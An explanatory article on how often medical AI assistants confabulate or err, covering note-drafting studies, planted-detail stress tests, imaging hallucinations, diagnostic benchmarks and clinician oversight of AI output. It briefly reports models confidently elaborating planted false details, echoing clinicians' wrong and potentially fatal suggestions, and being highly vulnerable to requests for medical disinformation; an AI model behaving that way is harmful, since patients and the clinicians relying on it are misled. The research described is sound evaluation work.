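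The same study includes a smaller but fairer comparison, in which clinicians wrote notes from transcripts and reviewers graded them by the same rules as the AI's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more confabulations and fewer omissions than the AI's. This comparison was one of the 18 set-ups, so the 1.47% seems to include a few human confabulations. The result suggests only that an older model and a clinician working from a transcript invent things about equally often. Doctors normally write notes after seeing the patient in person, and may do better or worse that way.

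For every count here, the reviewers treated the transcript as accurate. If speech-recognition software had misheard the patient and the note repeated the mistake, they would have marked the sentence as correct.

### How many notes contain an error

A doctor signs notes, so she will want to know how many notes contain a confabulation. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing one, and the chances are independent, then a note of 30 sentences is free of them with probability 0.9853 multiplied by itself 30 times:

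chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about 36% of notes would contain at least one confabulation, and about 18% would contain at least one major one, at a rate of 0.65% per sentence. A doctor who writes 20 such notes a day and corrects nothing would sign nearly nine confabulated sentences a day, about four of them major.

The assumption that errors are independent is probably false. A model that misidentifies a patient's medicine may list the wrong drug under current medications, give a wrong reason for it and continue it in the plan. Such clustering leaves the average at 0.44 errors per note but concentrates the errors in fewer notes.

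| How 0.44 errors per note are distributed | Notes with at least one | Errors in each affected note |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one in a note | 44% | 1 |
| Independently | 36% | 1.2 |
| Always in groups of three | 14% | 3.2 |

A company could therefore quote 14% or 44% for the same number of false sentences. The difference matters to doctors in practice because, if errors cluster, finding one is a good reason to read the rest of that note slowly.

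Errors in this study clustered by set-up. When the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note, it produced 54 confabulations in 25 notes, compared with nine for a plain structured prompt. This set-up accounts for 28% of all the confabulations in the study but under 6% of the notes. Without it, the average falls from 0.42 to 0.32 confabulations per note. In the set-up with three confabulations, at most 12% of notes can have contained one. GPT-4 therefore has no single confabulation rate for note drafting, and a hospital that changes the instructions may need to measure the rate again.

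### Questions with a trap

The highest rates come from tests designed to induce errors. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a disease, symptom or test, and used them to test six models (Medical Economics, 2025). Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that the models often accepted the invented detail as real and confidently explained the nonexistent condition.

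eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations* gives an average failure rate of 66%, with a range across the tests of 50% to 82%. When the researchers added a line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44%. One of them described this as cutting the errors "nearly in half", but it is a cut of a third.

A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar test to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a warning in the prompt, GPT-5's rate dropped to 7.67%, far below the average for the six earlier models. A hospital can put such a warning into every prompt, but a patient using an ordinary chatbot at home probably won't.

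None of these percentages is the rate at which a clinical assistant confabulates in use, because every case contained a trap. The rate in use depends on how often real questions do:

rate in use = (share of questions with a false detail × failure rate on those) + (share without × failure rate on the rest)

If 2% of real questions contain a false detail and the model confabulates in response to 65% of them, those questions add 1.3 percentage points to its overall confabulation rate. If 20% contain one, they add 13 points. Nobody seems to have measured what share of real questions contain a false detail.

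False details in real questions also differ from planted ones. Few doctors will ask about a disease that doesn't exist, but many will pass on an allergy entered in the wrong chart or a drug name the patient misremembered. These errors are harder to spot than an invented disease, because the drug is real but this patient doesn't take it. Even for questions that contain a false detail, the planted-detail rate could therefore overstate or understate the rate in practice.

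A model warned to distrust its information might also doubt true details, such as a rare but correct diagnosis. The study could not measure this because it included no cases in which all the information was correct. In the terms of the chest pain example, it measured something like sensitivity but not specificity.

Mount Sinai's researchers present their method as a stress test, and it works well as one. In February 2026 they released a larger collection of medical misinformation, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* suggests that hospitals and developers use it to check whether new models do better than earlier ones. In a more hostile kind of test, researchers ask models to write medical disinformation. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that all the models, including those best at diagnosis and record analysis, were highly vulnerable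 to such requests. That matters for misuse, but it doesn't show how often models confabulate when a doctor wants an accurate discharge letter.

Some tests mix trap questions with ordinary ones, which makes their overall rates even harder to interpret. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. The same models would presumably have scored better if the test had included 10 such questions instead of 45.

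### Invented findings and disputed labels

Imaging studies add another unit, the share of exams with an error. *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*, from AuntMinnieEurope, covers a study in which 60% of GPT-5's imaging exam descriptions included at least one finding that wasn't there, up from 46.8% for GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-5's rate was 73.8% on CT scans and 26.4% on X-rays. Part of that gap may exist because a CT scan shows more anatomy to comment on, and any per-exam rate rises with the number of statements made about each exam. Omissions also rose between the two models, from 16.2% to 22.2%, so the increase in false findings did not come with fewer missed ones.

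Disagreement over what counts as a hallucination can also change the measured rate. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, four experts graded the model's treatment recommendations. GPT-5 repeatedly suggested zoledronic acid, a drug that slows bone loss, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but it is not recognized in cancer care. Three experts called the suggestion incorrect, and the fourth called it a hallucination. Only the fourth reported any hallucinations, so the model's rate by majority vote would be zero, although the patient would have received the same wrong schedule under either label.

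### 83% on very hard cases

Accuracy tests avoid this argument by counting every wrong answer, whatever its cause. The most striking recent result is for MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses patients step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI gets all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO has to choose what to ask, which examination findings matter and which tests to order, and it revises its hypotheses as the answers come in. To do this, it has a language model play a panel of clinical experts working on the case together.

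Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on a study, published in Science in October 2026, in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of more than 300 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

These differences are too large to explain away entirely, but the physicians were generalists working alone. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, and that the study didn't test them. He also notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel added a further gain. The best results came from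 using GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The physicians got 53% of the simulated emergency cases wrong, while studies of real emergency departments mostly find error rates between 3% and 10%. The simulated cases must have been much harder than those in an ordinary shift, or the doctors did worse because they couldn't look at the patient or call a colleague. In either case, the system's 20% error rate shouldn't be assumed to hold in a real emergency department.

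Published cases also have a known diagnosis, usually an interesting one. In a real clinic, many patients' symptoms go away without anyone learning the cause, and a test that includes only seriously ill patients can't measure how often a system would alarm healthy ones. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and go home before the last test. The score depends on the final diagnosis, so a correct answer could be based on a reference or finding that the model made up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

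### Grading errors by danger

In most of these rates, a wrong shoe size in the chart counts the same as a wrong insulin dose. Several groups have tried to account for how serious each error is.

The simplest way to judge how serious an error is is to ask clinicians what it could do. Asgari and colleagues went beyond classifying errors as major or minor, using a method from medical device safety that combines an error's likelihood with the severity of its consequences. Their likelihood bands are broad enough that an error found in 11% of notes and one found in 59% both count as "medium", so a set-up's error rate could rise fivefold without reaching a higher band.

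Allaf and Ozcan sorted their models' confabulations into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers. They argue that an invented treatment protocol and an invented citation should be weighted differently, because a clinician would act on them differently. This seems right, though an invented citation can also be dangerous if it persuades a doctor to trust bad advice.

Expert grading is slow, so Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to automate it by searching answers for risky language, such as instructions to stop a drug or go to hospital. Each phrase carries a weight that Doshi set by hand, and the score adjusts for the length of the answer:

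risk score = (sum of the weights of the risky phrases) / (1 + log(1 + length))

The method requires few resources, but it doesn't check whether the advice is right. In one test question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait at home. "Go to the emergency room" raises the score, although it is good advice. A bland answer with none of the listed phrases would score zero, even though the patient could die as a result. Doshi states that the score measures potential impact and does not detect confabulation. The models tested were small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

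Wind, Nguyen and colleagues found a better compromise in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). They used 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist labelled in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. They called it dangerous overconfidence if the model kept choosing that option when asked the same question repeatedly. They tested 34 models that anyone can download, with six kinds of help. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

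| Help the model received | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |
| An explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
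| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |

The title overstates what these averages show. Whatever help the model had, 40% to 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so high-risk errors mostly fell along with errors in general. The exception was the move from one search to several. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but high-risk errors also rose by 0.7 points, and dangerous overconfidence went back up to 8.0%, the same as with no help. The 0.7-point increase is only one or two questions out of 200. The overconfidence result is more reliable because it also appears in the individual models. Compared with no help, several rounds of search made 18 of the 34 models worse on this measure and only 14 better.

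This is still a useful warning for anyone buying a clinical assistant. The more elaborate search would score higher on accuracy but would also give the doctor more wrong answers that are harmful and stable.

Asking the model again is a poor way to find high-risk errors. With no help, the average consistency score was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. In Meyer's experiment, physicians' confidence was a similarly weak guide to whether they were right. Asking other models is not much better. When Wind and colleagues let three models vote, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions.

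The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On the worst 15, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error without help. Those 15 questions are 7.5% of the test but must account for between a third and three-fifths of all the high-risk errors. Almost no patient would therefore face the average risk of 12%. Most would face a lower one, but a patient whose case resembled one of the 15 would probably get a dangerous answer from whichever model the hospital had bought.

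Wind and colleagues also found that the kind of help explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model family explained only 8%. That fits the large differences between set-ups in note drafting. But most of the 45% must come from the two conditions that included an explanation written by a clinician who knew the answer, which no hospital can provide. Among the four realistic kinds of help, accuracy differed by less than five points.

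### Older models and simulated patients

None of these studies measured confabulation during routine care, and there seems to be no published rate for the models released in autumn 2026.

| Source | Main result | Models | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of note sentences confabulated | GPT-4 | Mock consultations |
| Omar and colleagues | 65% of runs adopted a planted detail | GPT-5 | Written cases |
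| AuntMinnieEurope | 60% of exams had an invented finding | GPT-5 | Medical images |
| Wind and colleagues | 12.0% high-risk errors without help | 34 downloadable models | Multiple-choice questions |
| Microsoft AI | 83% of very hard cases correct | Best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | Simulated patients |

Models keep improving, so the older figures for diagnosis from text are probably safe to treat as upper limits. The older confabulation figures are less safe to treat this way, because GPT-5 did worse than an earlier OpenAI model on both planted details and scans.

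A clinic could collect some of the missing evidence itself. If reviewers compare 300 notes with recordings of the visits and find no major confabulation, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its notes contain one. Asgari and colleagues paid their reviewers £5 a note, and at that rate having two reviewers check each of the 300 notes would cost £3,000. Getting patients' consent to keep the recordings may well be harder than paying for the review.

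## What is left after a clinician checks the output

Most published error rates describe an assistant working alone. A patient whose clinician reads the output first faces a different rate, because the clinician removes some of the assistant's errors and may add others. Three numbers determine the residual error rate (R): the assistant's own error rate (e), the chance that the clinician catches a wrong output (d), and the chance that the clinician wrongly overrides a correct one (f).

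R = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 10% are wrong. A clinician who catches 60% of the 100 wrong answers and overrides 5% of the 900 right ones misses 40 errors and introduces 45 new ones. That leaves 85 errors, so the residual error rate, R, is 8.5%.

Now suppose a newer model errs only 2% of the time. The clinician rarely finds anything wrong, so she pays less attention and catches only 30% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, she lets through 14 of the 20 wrong ones and wrongly changes 49 of the 980 correct ones, so R is 6.3%. The assistant makes a fifth as many errors as before, but patients get only about a quarter fewer. They would be better off if nobody checked, since the assistant alone would make 20 errors instead of 63.

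The example is slightly too pessimistic, because a clinician who has stopped looking for errors would probably also override fewer correct answers. But if f also halves, to 2.5%, R is still 3.9%, nearly twice the assistant's own error rate. A clinician's check reduces errors overall only if f is below ed / (1 − e). For a clinician who catches 60% of errors, that limit is 6.7% when the assistant errs 10% of the time and 1.2% when it errs 2% of the time.

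The formula suits decisions better than notes. A doctor seldom changes a true sentence in a draft into a false one, so for notes f is close to zero and the effect of the check depends almost entirely on d.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with too little checking. A brief from AHRQ, the US agency that published the disputed review of emergency departments, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely errs. It adds that people rely too much on automation especially when they are rushed or overworked. The drop from 60% to 30% in the example is invented, and experiments have to measure how many errors clinicians catch.

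### Sham results on 90 chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had made up and presented as the output of AI programs. Twelve results were wrong: four cancers labelled "normal" and eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal". One radiologist realised the results were not from AI, so the analysis covers the other five.

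Without AI, the radiologists missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time. When the sham AI called those cancers normal, they missed them 20.7% to 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's results, so they caught 67% to 79% of its misses. When the AI raised false alarms for eight healthy patients, the radiologists recommended a follow-up scan 80.5% to 86.0% of the time, so they caught only 14% to 20% of those errors.

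The second catch rate is much lower mainly because the eight healthy patients were hard to recognize as healthy. Even without AI, the radiologists had recommended a scan for 51.4% of them. The wrong label added 29 to 35 percentage points to the radiologists' false alarms and 18 to 30 points to their misses, so its influence was broadly similar in both cases. A low d can therefore reflect a hard case as well as a careless reader.

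The radiologists missed fewer cancers (20.7% compared with 33.0%) when the program drew a box around each suspicious area. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort, leaving more attention for the X-rays labelled normal. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms (80.5% compared with 86.0%) when they thought the AI's result would be deleted from the patient's file. Doctors may be reluctant to contradict a recorded result that a jury could later see.

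With five readers and four cancers, each percentage for misses depends on about 20 readings. An older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, found a similar effect. When detection software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers using it recognized the cancer, compared with 46% of readers working without it.

### A test that nobody ordered

Language models give reasons with their answers, which could make their errors easier or harder to spot. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied this in a trial in Pakistan, first released as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Bihorac (2026) describes one of its cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood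 contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the physicians never received.

All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included evaluating its answers. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the physicians, while the other half had access to accurate advice throughout.

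The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 points. The drop must have been larger among those who consulted ChatGPT. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that physicians who took it could still be misled by flawed advice.

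*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes another study, published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. A doctor who reviewed 20 notes a day with GPT-4's confabulation rate and caught 15.8% of the errors would still sign about seven confabulated sentences a day. Experienced doctors reviewing visits they remember should do better, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

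AI explanations don't reliably help people notice errors. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

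Catch rates in these experiments probably differ from those in practice, but it isn't obvious whether they are higher or lower. Participants who see wrong advice in half their cases have more reason to be suspicious than a doctor whose assistant is nearly always right, which could raise catch rates in the experiments. But participants may also be less careful because no real patient suffers from their mistakes, which could lower the rates.

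### Doubting the right answers

Few experiments measure how often clinicians reject correct advice. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) allows rough estimates of both d and f. The researchers gave 20 Japanese physicians 20 written cases, each with a history that software had taken from a real patient and the software's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis in ten cases. Half the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list. The researchers hoped this question would make these physicians trust the software to the right degree.

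Answering the question did not improve physicians' diagnoses. Those who answered it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the others 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. They recognized the problem in 36 of 100 judgments of bad lists and wrongly doubted the list in 13 of 100 judgments of good ones. If a clinician with those rates corrected every error she recognized but replaced every right answer she doubted with a wrong one, checking an assistant that errs 10% of the time would raise the error rate to 18%.

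For these cases, with half the lists wrong, the formula gives an R of 38.5%, but the physicians got 58.5% wrong. A physician who recognizes a bad list still has to find the right diagnosis, and even a good list has nine wrong entries. Even when the physicians judged the list correctly, they diagnosed only 54.5% of cases correctly. The formula assumes that a clinician who catches an error also fixes it, so it underestimates the error rate for difficult diagnoses.

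*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports clear undertrust of AI in an experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians estimated the chance that a patient had a urinary tract infection, then saw a test result and estimated it again. Some were told that the result came from an AI tool, and others that it came from a dipstick, the usual quick urine test. The two were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored it. The physicians gave too little weight to negative AI results in particular, and so prescribed antibiotics more often than after a negative dipstick. The tool was hypothetical and made statistical predictions instead of writing text, so physicians may treat a fluent chatbot differently.

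An early trial with GPT-4 also suggests that doctors leave good answers unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to the model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning in a trial of 50 physicians, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access either didn't get the model's better answers from it or didn't accept them, and only the second failure counts towards f.

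In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues took this argument much further in an essay in JAMA. According to Medical Economics, they argue that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, having people correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. epocrates quotes their conclusion that AI alone may soon outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks, a prospect they call "unsettling" but say "seems probable". The arithmetic supports their argument if f stays near 5% while e falls to 2%. But f may also fall, since doctors may learn when not to change a good AI's output.

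### Speed dating and the 89% threshold

Tajima (2026) approaches the problem from the other end in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation of how accurate an assistant must be to keep errors below a chosen rate. The main version assumes that an error happens only when a nurse follows a wrong recommendation:

error = reliance × (1 − A)

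Here A is the assistant's accuracy, and reliance is the chance that the nurse follows it. This is the formula for R with f set to zero. In the simulation, reliance rises with the assistant's accuracy and the task's complexity, and falls with the nurse's experience. When the assistant is 89% accurate, a novice with a complex task follows it about 94% of the time, which produces an error rate of about 10%. The assistant must therefore be at least 89% accurate to keep her error rate below 10%, and at least 78% accurate to keep it below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task, the required accuracies are 81% and 54%.

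None of the data came from nurses. Tajima estimated the effect of accuracy from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers used a computer's predictions to guess whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds rather than estimating them from data, and recommends using the thresholds to compare situations, not as standards. In the simulation, Tajima also puts current general-purpose models at 50% to 70% accuracy on complex clinical tasks, citing studies published in 2024. Microsoft's system has since reached 83% on very hard cases.

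The variations are more useful than the headline threshold. In one, the nurse can also be wrong when she overrides the assistant:

error = reliance × (1 − A) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − nurse's own accuracy)

An experienced nurse doing a simple task often overrides the AI assistant. If she is right 80% of the time on her own, the pair's error rate can't fall below 8.6%, even with a perfect assistant. If she is right 70% of the time or less, no assistant can get the rate below 10%.

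In another variation, the nurse can partly tell wrong recommendations from right ones. If a novice with a complex task is only half as likely to follow wrong recommendations, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% drops from 78% to 52%. Helping her recognize errors would then substitute for 26 points of model accuracy, and a hospital might find that easier than getting a better model.

The speed-dating data also suggest that vigilance declines slowly as accuracy improves. Reliance rose by only about two points for each ten-point gain in accuracy. It would have to rise far more steeply to halve d, as the worked example does.

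But each worker in one of the experiments made only 30 predictions, and a doctor who has used an accurate assistant for a year may behave differently.

### When the same cue misleads both

How many errors a clinician catches also depends on whether she would have made the same ones. Suppose a doctor alone would misdiagnose 150 of 1,000 patients and an AI assistant alone would misdiagnose 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about roughly 15 patients. If both tend to misdiagnose the same confusing cases, they might both be wrong about 60. If the doctor settled every disagreement correctly, 15 errors would remain in the first situation and 60 in the second, even though her own accuracy and the assistant's are the same in both.

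A doctor and an AI assistant can make the same error because they rely on the same faulty chart or reason badly in the same way. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study in which AI models showed cognitive biases that were often stronger than those of practicing doctors. The doctor can also pass her own mistake to the assistant. If the Swiss doctors who mistook necrotizing fasciitis for erysipelas had asked an assistant which antibiotic to try next for erysipelas, their question would have contained the misdiagnosis.

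Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, first alone and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in theirs. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Expert lists, which contained the right diagnosis, raised the rate by 20.4 points, though the models may have copied some of those answers.

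The models also repeated some of the clinician's next steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues found that running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average rate from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy in the three models they tested this way, but a clinician who is confidently wrong won't report being unsure.

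An AI's agreement with a doctor is weak evidence that she is right. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 American physicians worked through cases with an AI. When the AI had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges analyzed, compared with only 3% when it answered first. AHRQ notes that clinicians may examine an output less carefully when it supports what they already suspect, so they are especially likely to miss a mistake of their own that the AI has repeated.

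A doctor's check may not be independent, even when it is conscientious. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed physicians about using chatbots, and one answer became the paper's title, *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*. That check works only where the physician's knowledge is sound. Huang and colleagues found a related problem in Denmark, where some physicians saw a dipstick result alongside an AI prediction that had already taken it into account. The researchers had explained this, but the physicians still responded almost as strongly as if the two results had been independent.

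W. Michael Brode argues in a 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots add up instead of cancelling out, according to Seugling's summary in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (2026). According to Bihorac, Brode advises clinicians to form their own assessment before consulting AI and wants developers to build that step into their software.

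The advice is sensible, but little evidence supports it. In the trial with 70 physicians, reasoning scores averaged 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not significant. Whoever went second had seen the other's answer, so the trial did not test keeping the two opinions apart. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became gradually less reliable, and recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

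### Brain scans in Moscow

AI and radiologists don't always make the same errors. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, examined 3,409 brain scans from 67 Moscow hospitals, of which 1,101 showed bleeding inside the skull. Three commercial AI services had analyzed the scans, and the radiologists could look at the results if they wished. The radiologists caught all 45 bleeds that the AI missed, but they missed 12 that it had flagged. The AI raised 293 false alarms and the radiologists raised four.

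The AI was therefore wrong about 9.9% of the scans, and the radiologists were wrong about 0.5% of them. In the formula, d was at least 98.8% and f was about 0.4% to 0.5%.

| Source | Who checked | Wrong outputs caught (d) | Right outputs doubted or overridden (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoo | Junior clinicians, medical information | 15.8% | Not given |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Radiologists, AI false alarms | 14–20% | Not given |
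| Bernstein and colleagues | Radiologists, AI misses | 67–79% | Not given |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | Physicians, lists of diagnoses | 36% | 13% |
| Khoruzhaya and colleagues | Radiologists, brain scans | At least 98.8% | 0.4–0.5% |

The Moscow figures probably overstate the radiologists' accuracy. The experts who decided what each scan showed could see the radiologists' reports, which may have made them more likely to agree. Some radiologists may also have ignored the AI and read the scans as usual instead of checking its output. That would still help to explain the high catch rate. A radiologist can see the whole scan and form an opinion without the AI, whereas a doctor reading an answer about an unfamiliar disease may have little else to go on.

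The study had no group of radiologists working without AI, so it doesn't show that the AI prevented any errors. But a second radiologist could have caught the 12 missed bleeds by rereading every scan that the AI flagged and the first radiologist cleared. There were about 300 of these scans, or 25 for each missed bleed.

Other studies suggest that AI assistance can reduce errors. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which an AI assistant improved accuracy in detecting brain bleeds by about 3%, for both radiologists and other doctors. The radiologists in Bernstein's study were more accurate with AI than without it whenever its result was correct. Tajima cites an experiment with 223 physicians and nurses assessing wounds, in which correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold, but wrong advice lowered accuracy. Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how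 often it is right, and many experiments include far more wrong advice than a good assistant would give.

A residual error rate of 8.5% or 6.3% is a clear improvement for a doctor who would otherwise misdiagnose 15% of her patients, though a very accurate assistant might do better alone.

*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, recommends testing whether the clinician and the AI together reason better than the clinician alone. Bihorac proposes a demonstration that a hospital could request before buying a diagnostic tool. The physician and the AI separately record their impressions of the same case, and the hospital then watches what happens when they disagree. Using old cases with known diagnoses would let the hospital count both the AI errors its doctors catch and the correct AI answers they reject, without putting a patient at risk.

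## Whether AI should have to err less than clinicians do

When researchers ask, most people say they would tolerate fewer errors from AI than from clinicians. This may be a reasonable response to how AI goes wrong, or it may be distrust of machines. The reason matters because too strict a limit can keep a useful assistant away from patients who would be safer with it.

### Two and a half missed emergencies

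For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden in 2025. The questionnaire described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG. Respondents were told how well people do each task now and asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss and how many it should be allowed to refer needlessly. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) responded.

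In the chest pain case, a nurse correctly refers 84 of 100 emergencies but also refers 66 of 100 patients who don't need it. The physicians wanted an AI to catch 95 of the 100 emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups would allow 50 needless referrals. Applied to a phone line with 1,000 callers, 50 of them with an emergency, the answers look like this:

| Standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed, of 50 | Needless referrals, of 950 |
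|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse now | 84% | 34% | 8 | 627 |
| Physicians' limit for AI | 95% | 50% | 2.5 | 475 |
| Public's limit for AI | 100% | 50% | 0 | 475 |

An assistant with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would miss three fewer emergencies and make 437 fewer needless referrals than this nurse, but it would still be unacceptable under both groups' limits.

An AI could catch every emergency by flagging everyone, as the general practitioner Rasmus Arvidsson warns in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, but the limit on needless referrals rules this out. Nobody could ever show, however, that an assistant meets the public's limit. Even if it caught 300 emergencies in a row, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%, and the phone line would need about 6,000 calls to get that many emergencies.

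Respondents set limits for AI, but they seem not to have been asked what they would accept from a nurse. Missing 16% of emergencies is not a good record, and some respondents might have demanded 95% from a newly hired nurse too. The survey shows that people want better care than it described, but not that they hold machines to a stricter standard than nurses.

### 6.8% for the AI, 11.3% for a colleague

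A smaller and much less formal Danish survey did ask about both. A radiology department in Copenhagen had started using an AI program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis on X-rays, and the program got the first patient wrong. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) write that the team was surprised by its own scepticism afterwards. At a morning meeting, they asked the staff, including secretaries, what error rate was acceptable for people reading these X-rays, and then for AI. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

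Those averages cover 44 people and leave out one who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, so the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear. The staff's answers also varied widely. For AI, the standard deviation was 8.8 percentage points, which is more than the average.

In an earlier test, the program was wrong 13% of the time, and human readers disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The program therefore erred about twice as often as the staff would allow, but some of the human readers would have exceeded the more lenient limit for humans. At an error rate of 13%, the first patient's result had about a one in eight chance of being wrong, so the team could learn very little from that mistake.

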